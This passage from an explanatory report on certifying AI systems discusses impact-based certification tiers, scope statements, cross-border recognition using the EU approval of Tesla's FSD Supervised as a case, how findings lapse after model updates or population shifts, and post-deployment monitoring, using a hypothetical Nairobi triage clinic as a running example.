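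These discoveries are useful, and testing either model alone would have missed them, but they are weaker evidence that the grades are right. The researchers collected no data on how either system performed, so they tested only the half of the procedure that examines process. They also used the first case to design the grading scheme, and they interviewed nobody in need of housing. The housing tool's user found some questions hard to follow and doubted that applicants would understand them at all.

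Kim and colleagues also interviewed six experts in auditing and governance. Most found the procedure comprehensive, but some warned that assessors' judgements could be inconsistent. One expert could not imagine any organisation they had worked with submitting to an outside assessment. The researchers call their evidence exploratory. The accounting firm PwC, which sells assurance, paid for part of the research. A buyer can't rely on a grade that depends on who gave it, so a natural next step would be to have two teams grade the same system separately.

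### Certifying results in use

Papakonstantinou and colleagues want certificates to cover what happens to people after an organisation starts using an AI system. Their proposal, which the Digital Trust Council published in July 2026, compares ten existing standards, laws and tools. They rated ISO/IEC 42001 strong on independent assurance but gave it the lowest mark for measuring impact, and none of the ten got the highest mark for impact. They point out that a system could satisfy ISO/IEC 42001, the EU's AI Act and the American government's risk framework without measurably benefiting its users.

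Under the proposal, a better scheme would have to produce comparable results, evaluate systems in use, measure benefits as well as harms, be independent of the AI industry, and give buyers a signal they can understand. Certificates would come in tiers, an idea taken partly from LEED, a rating system for green buildings. Developers could reach the lowest tier with evidence that responsible developers already have. Higher tiers would require stronger evidence of good results, much as a randomised trial counts for more in medicine than an expert's opinion.

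The proposal would give the clinic's director something much closer to what she needs, but it doesn't yet set measures or pass marks, and nobody has tried it. The lowest tier could also mislead her. It would rest mainly on the developer's existing evidence, but because the scheme is known for measuring results, she might take the badge to mean that someone had measured them. LEED lets a building offset weakness in one area with strength in another, but a triage scheme would need firm minimums so that a shorter morning queue could not offset missed infections.

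Someone must also choose which result to measure. In the Penda Health trial in Nairobi, clinicians with the AI assistant made fewer errors, but their patients reported recoveries similar to those of other patients. A certifier that counted errors could have passed the assistant, while one that required better recoveries would have had to refuse or ask for a larger trial. Papakonstantinou and colleagues want the people a system affects to help define its benefits, so patients in Nairobi would have a say in which result the certifier should count.

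## Whether a certificate holds in another country or after an update

Suppose the triage assistant passes a trial in clinics around Nairobi and a certifier signs the certificate. A clinic in Tanzania then wants to buy the assistant, and the European firm would rather not pay for a second trial. A month later the Californian developer updates the model, and the director of the first clinic wonders whether her certificate is still valid.

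Trade officials and accreditors have long wanted products to be tested once and accepted everywhere. Members of the World Trade Organization have agreed to accept each other's test results and certificates whenever possible, provided they are satisfied that the foreign procedure gives as much assurance as their own. Repeated tests cost money and delay useful products, and a government can use a pointless local test to protect local firms. If a small country insisted on its own test, some sellers might choose not to sell there.

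Kalkar and colleagues start from the opposite principle, that a finding should not pass automatically to another setting, population or jurisdiction. Under this principle, someone in Tanzania could still look at the Kenyan evidence and decide that the two clinics are similar enough for the finding to apply, if the certificate states exactly what the assessor examined.

### What a scope statement contains

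Each finding would come with a record of at least six items. The entries here are invented, and the last column gives a change that the Nairobi clinic's certificate would not cover.

| Item | Entry | Change that would fall outside it |
|---|---|---|
| System, version, components and connections | Release 4 of the assistant, running on the developer's March model | The developer replaces the March model |
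| Purpose, permitted and excluded uses, setting | Sorting walk-in patients into three queues, but not advising on treatment | Nurses start asking it about doses |
| Users, people affected, who decides | Trained nurses, who make the final decision | The clinic puts untrained staff on the desk |
| Data, outputs and outside tools that affect results | Notes that nurses type in Kiswahili and English | Patients type their own complaints on a tablet |
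| Safeguards and oversight | A doctor re-checks everyone the assistant tells to wait | The doctor moves to other work |
| What the assessor left out | Newborns and night shifts | The clinic begins opening at night |

The Tanzanian buyer can compare her clinic with the trial clinics on each item in the list. If her clinic has the same release and similarly trained nurses but no doctor, the finding doesn't cover it, because the Nairobi result depended on someone catching the assistant's mistakes. A national border is only a rough guide to whether two places of use are alike. An expensive private hospital in Nairobi, where patients fill in forms in English, might differ from the trial clinics even more than her clinic does.

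If every difference on the list counted, a certificate could become useless, because its findings would apply only where the assessor made them and only until the next update. Someone has to judge which differences matter, and the existing recognition agreements were not designed to help with that.

### What recognition vouches for

Governments and accreditors have separate ways of recognising foreign assessments. In a mutual recognition agreement, two governments accept assessments done by bodies in each other's territory, usually to check products against the importing country's rules. Under a 1998 agreement, for example, designated American laboratories can assess radio equipment against EU requirements, so the maker doesn't have to send it to a laboratory in Europe.

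Accreditors have their own international agreements to recognise each other. An accreditor can join if accreditors from several countries inspect its work and find it competent. The other members then treat the laboratories and certifiers it has accredited as equivalent to those they accredited themselves.

Both arrangements concern the competence of the assessor. If Germany's accreditor has approved a laboratory, a Kenyan buyer has good reason to think that the laboratory measures accurately and keeps proper records. For a steel bolt, this is nearly all the buyer needs, because the bolt will hold the same load in Mombasa as in Hamburg. But if the laboratory tested the triage assistant just as competently on German patients, the buyer would still not know how the assistant would triage a Kenyan child with malaria.

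No agreement between governments appears yet to require one country to accept another's certificate of how an AI system behaves. The EU's AI Act allows assessors in another country to do the work of notified bodies if the EU makes an agreement with that country, but they would be checking systems against European law. ISO/IEC 42001 certificates are not a substitute, since they cover only how a company manages its AI. The government institutes that tested models together in Kiswahili and other languages share methods and results but don't have to accept each other's findings.

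### Approving a car in advance

Cars are a useful comparison because they are now partly AI systems and governments have recognised each other's approvals of them for decades. In the United States, a carmaker certifies that its own cars meet federal safety standards, and the regulator checks afterwards. In the EU, a national authority must approve a type of vehicle before the maker can sell it. Other EU countries may not then refuse the vehicle, and some countries outside the EU, such as Norway and Switzerland, also recognise the approval, according to Traficom, Finland's transport agency.

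This is about as close as any field comes to "tested once, accepted everywhere", and it works because the authorities all apply the same detailed rules. Tesla's "Full Self-Driving (Supervised)" did not fit those rules. It steers, brakes and accelerates on city streets and motorways while the driver watches the road with hands off the wheel. EU law allows exceptions for new technology if the maker shows it is at least as safe as the rules require. An approval under such an exception is provisional and at first applies only in the country that grants it. Other member states may recognise it until a committee of all 27 votes on whether to extend it to the whole EU.

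The Dutch vehicle authority, RDW, granted Tesla's FSD Supervised a provisional approval on 10 April 2026, after more than 18 months of examination. Electrek (2026) reported that Tesla had submitted documents on more than 400 requirements. RDW's *Explanation of the type approval of FSD Supervised* describes over 1,000 test runs by RDW itself, which took more than 3,000 hours on test tracks and public roads, including in busy cities and extreme weather. RDW also used data from 1.8 million kilometres that cars with the system had driven in Europe. It compared these cars with recent Teslas without the system, and its data experts checked Tesla's statistics.

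Tesla had far more experience with the system in the United States, but the American and European versions run different software, so RDW does not consider them comparable. Both versions had the brand name "Full Self-Driving", so a certificate for that name would have covered two different products. In April RDW described the system as safer than other driver assistance systems, but in June it said only that the system was at least as safe.

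### What the other countries decided

Bernd van Nieuwenhoven, who manages type approvals at the Dutch regulator RDW, told Reuters of Tesla's self-driving software, "If it is good enough for the Netherlands, it is good enough for Europe" (CNA, *Dutch regulator to seek EU approval for Tesla's self-driving software*). ETSC, a Brussels non-profit that campaigns for road safety, objected in *Tesla approval pushes Europe towards a road safety cliff edge* (2026) that hands-off driving could spread across Europe on the strength of a single national approval. It also asked RDW to publish its evidence that the system makes roads safer. RDW replied in general terms that it can't always disclose the commercially sensitive information manufacturers give it.

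The main sources for the decisions below are Tesla Mag's *« Avec possibilité de vote »* (2026), TimesLIVE's *Sweden may oppose Tesla’s supervised self-driving tech in Europe over speeding concerns* (2026) and Lautier's *Le FSD de Tesla arrive en Finlande*.

| Country | Decision in 2026 | Reported reason |
|---|---|---|
| Netherlands | Approved on 10 April | RDW's tests and its check of Tesla's data |
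| Lithuania, Estonia, Denmark, Belgium | Recognised the Dutch approval by 19 June | In Estonia, the driver remains responsible |
| Slovenia, Czech Republic, Croatia, Slovakia, Latvia | Recognised it by 3 November | Not reported |
| Finland | Recognised it on 11 November | Its own review, and changes that Tesla had made |
| Italy | Recognised it on 19 November | Not reported |
| Germany | No national approval, but supports EU approval | Tesla promised to limit speeding |
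| France | Refused in July, allowed tests with two cars in September | Speeding and driver attention |
| Sweden | No recognition; one of its agencies wanted a vote against | The system can exceed speed limits |

Finland came closest to what Kalkar and colleagues recommend. Traficom (2026) said in June that it was re-examining whether a driver whose hands were off the wheel could regain control on a slippery road, and how the system would overtake on two-way roads with bends and hills. It was also considering how often Finns would use the system to speed, since speeding is common there. But it accepted RDW's finding that cars that received the software still met the rules, so owners of unmodified cars would not need a new inspection.

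In November Traficom concluded that the system's design and evaluation had properly accounted for winter, but warned that snow or slush on the cameras could limit the system's performance (Tesla Mag, *La Finlande autorise le FSD de Tesla*, 2026). Tesla had meanwhile renamed the system Tesla Assisted Driving. The old name had been a particular problem in Finnish because its translation described a fully autonomous car.

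Sweden objected because drivers could set the system to go up to 50 per cent over the speed limit, and the Swedish Transport Administration thought no automated system should be able to break the law systematically. The objection had nothing to do with Swedish roads. Estonia also worried about speeding, but approved the system because the driver is legally responsible. Both countries knew what the system did but disagreed about what to allow, so more test runs could not have settled the matter.

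The disagreement improved the product. On 3 November RDW approved a reduction in the speed margin from 50 to 10 per cent, as Afonso (2026) reported in *Tesla FSD Speed Margin Cut to 10% From 50%*. Dutch drivers got the lower margin too, although their own authority had accepted the higher one in April. If the first approval had automatically applied everywhere, Tesla would have had much less reason to reduce the margin. But the delay also meant that any safety benefit reached Finnish drivers seven months after Dutch ones.

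ETSC's *Q&A* (2026) gives 15 December as a possible date for a vote, after committee meetings in June and October ended without one. Approval needs at least 15 countries that together have at least 65 per cent of the EU's population. Tesla Mag, an enthusiasts' site, calculates that the twelve countries that allow the system have 28.6 per cent. Adding Germany and France would bring the total to 62.4 per cent. A country that allows the system at home can still vote against approval.

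Accounts differ on what happens if the vote fails. The Danish road authority told Reuters that a rejection would end the Dutch approval after six months, along with the national decisions based on it. RDW has said that without a majority the exemption would remain valid in the Netherlands and other countries could still adopt it. The two agencies may have different outcomes in mind, since a vote that falls short of a majority is not necessarily a formal rejection.

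### How a finding goes out of date

An update can change how an AI system behaves overnight. In 2023 Lingjiao Chen, Matei Zaharia and James Zou gave the same questions to the March and June versions of GPT-4. The March version correctly identified whether a number was prime 84 per cent of the time and the June version 51 per cent, about as good as guessing. GPT-3.5 improved on the same task over the same period. The task was narrow and developers have long since replaced these models, but a certificate issued in March for GPT-4's performance on this task, without specifying the version, would have been wrong by June.

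A new connection can have the same effect without any change to the model. Suppose the clinic lets its assistant book appointments. The assistant may sort patients as well as before, but it can now cancel a real appointment. The assessor never tested for that because the assistant couldn't do it at the time.

A certificate can also stop holding without any change to the software. In April 2020 the University of Michigan's hospital switched off Epic's sepsis model because it was producing spurious alerts. Samuel Finlayson and colleagues reported in the New England Journal of Medicine in 2021 that the pandemic had changed who was in the hospital. The clinic could see something similar in a cholera outbreak, or when experienced nurses leave and their replacements trust the assistant more.

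### Remedies for change

Brundage and colleagues warn that such changes can make an audit's conclusion misleading within days or weeks. The main remedies differ in what triggers a reassessment.

| Remedy | What prompts a new check | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Expiry date | A fixed period ends | The system may change the day after the certificate is issued |
| Automatic withdrawal | A listed assumption stops being true | Someone has to detect it, and users may suddenly be without a certificate |
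| Approval of each update | The maker wants to release it | Slows down urgent repairs |
| Changes approved in advance | A change goes beyond an agreed plan | Covers only changes that the maker can foresee |
| Rule on substantial modification | A change is large enough | The maker usually judges this first |
| Monitoring after release | Results get worse | Some people come to harm before anyone reacts |

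The simplest way to limit how long a certificate holds is to give it an expiry date. Under the AI Act, a notified body's certificate can last up to five years for AI in regulated products and four years for the other listed uses, and can be renewed after another assessment. Over four years, the developer behind the triage assistant might replace its model a dozen times. An expiry date is a sensible backstop for things that change slowly, such as how the European firm handles complaints, but it does little to address changes to the model.

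Brundage and colleagues want each audit finding to list its assumptions and lapse automatically when an important one fails. For the assistant, the firm's software could report the model's version to the certifier every morning, and an online register would mark the certificate as suspended if the version had changed. The register would be accurate, but a suspension would be awkward for a clinic with 40 people in the waiting room. The clinic would need a fallback, such as sorting patients by hand or keeping the old version until someone had tested the new one. Developers retire old versions, so the firm would have to negotiate a long enough overlap between the two.

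RDW goes further and checks every update of Tesla's system before release, according to CNA. One authority can manage this for one manufacturer's product, but it would be much harder for a health regulator with hundreds of AI products, many of which run on models that other companies update. Waiting for the check could also be dangerous if the update fixed a serious fault.

The US Food and Drug Administration lets the maker of a medical device that uses AI submit a plan with its original application, describing the changes it expects to make, how it will test each one and what could go wrong. If the agency authorises the plan, the maker can make those changes without a new application. The European firm might propose to add new Kiswahili phrases whenever it likes, as long as each release still gets 3,000 saved cases right. But it could not describe how the Californian developer will change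 the model next year. It might promise to rerun the saved cases on any new model, but those cases were chosen with the old model's mistakes in mind, and a new model may make different ones.

The AI Act's broader rule on substantial modification requires a new conformity assessment for a high-risk system if someone changes its intended purpose or makes an unplanned change that affects whether it meets the Act's requirements. Changes that the provider planned and the original assessment covered don't count as substantial. If a hospital in Lisbon made a substantial modification, it would take on the provider's duties, so it would have good reason to ask before connecting the assistant to anything new. But a firm that would have to pay for a new assessment has an incentive to call a change minor, and it may not know how much the developer has changed the underlying model.

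### Monitoring as a condition

None of the rules about software changes would have revealed Michigan's problem, because Epic's software had not changed. Only someone monitoring the results could have noticed it. Kalkar and colleagues therefore want verification to continue after deployment, using incidents and evidence from real use. A certificate could require this, and a clinic that stopped reporting its results would lose it.

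RDW is temporarily requiring monthly instead of yearly reports on Tesla's system. In June it announced that nearly 40,000 cars had driven about 24 million kilometres in the Netherlands "without any relevant incidents". It did not define "relevant", and the distance is short for judging the worst accidents. Traffic in western Europe involves on the order of one death per 200 million kilometres. At that rate, the chance of driving 24 million kilometres without a death is about 89 per cent, so a system somewhat more dangerous than a human driver could easily have the same record. The figures are better evidence that the system does not often cause obvious problems.

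Monitoring one clinic has the same limitation. Suppose the assistant puts one in a thousand patients with danger signs in the slowest queue, and an update raises that to one in a hundred. A clinic that sees three such patients a day would need about 100 days to have a 95 per cent chance of seeing even one mistake, and one mistake could be bad luck. A hundred similar clinics reporting together would expect about 21 mistakes in the first week, compared with two before the update. The increase would be hard to miss if doctors had re-checked the patients and someone was collecting the reports.

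Brundage and colleagues would have auditors periodically examine things that change slowly, such as management, review major changes and serious incidents when they happen, and monitor fast-changing parts of a system automatically. This seems right for the clinic too, with the amount of retesting matched to the change. A new model should at least have to pass the saved cases and a silent trial on current patients before nurses see its proposals. If the firm redesigns the screen but keeps the model, watching nurses use the new screen would make more sense.

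### Dividing the work between countries

Under an international guideline from 1998, a drug regulator can accept clinical trials from abroad. If the drug might work differently in the local population, for example because of genetics, diet or medical practice, the regulator can ask the company for a smaller "bridging" study instead of a repeat of the whole trial programme.

Countries could try something similar for AI. Kenya might accept a foreign assessor's findings on whether the developer's training data contained the test questions, whether the European firm's servers are secure, and which version of the model the product uses. Kenya would check locally whether the assistant recognises a seizure from a grandmother's description, how often its warnings are right, and what nurses do with them. Tanzania might then accept some of Kenya's results on Kiswahili but run its own trial in clinics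 without a doctor. Some findings, such as whether the model resists hidden instructions, would be hard to classify as general or local, because safeguards have held up worse in some languages than in others.

Kenya could test the division before relying on it. For the first ten products, it would repeat the supposedly general tests as well as run the local ones. If the foreign and Kenyan results of a test kept differing, Kenya would move that test to its local list. Even if all ten results matched, the true rate of mismatches could still be as high as about one in four. Thirty matches out of thirty would lower that limit to roughly one in ten, and Kenya could reach thirty sooner if Tanzania and Uganda repeated the tests on ten products each.
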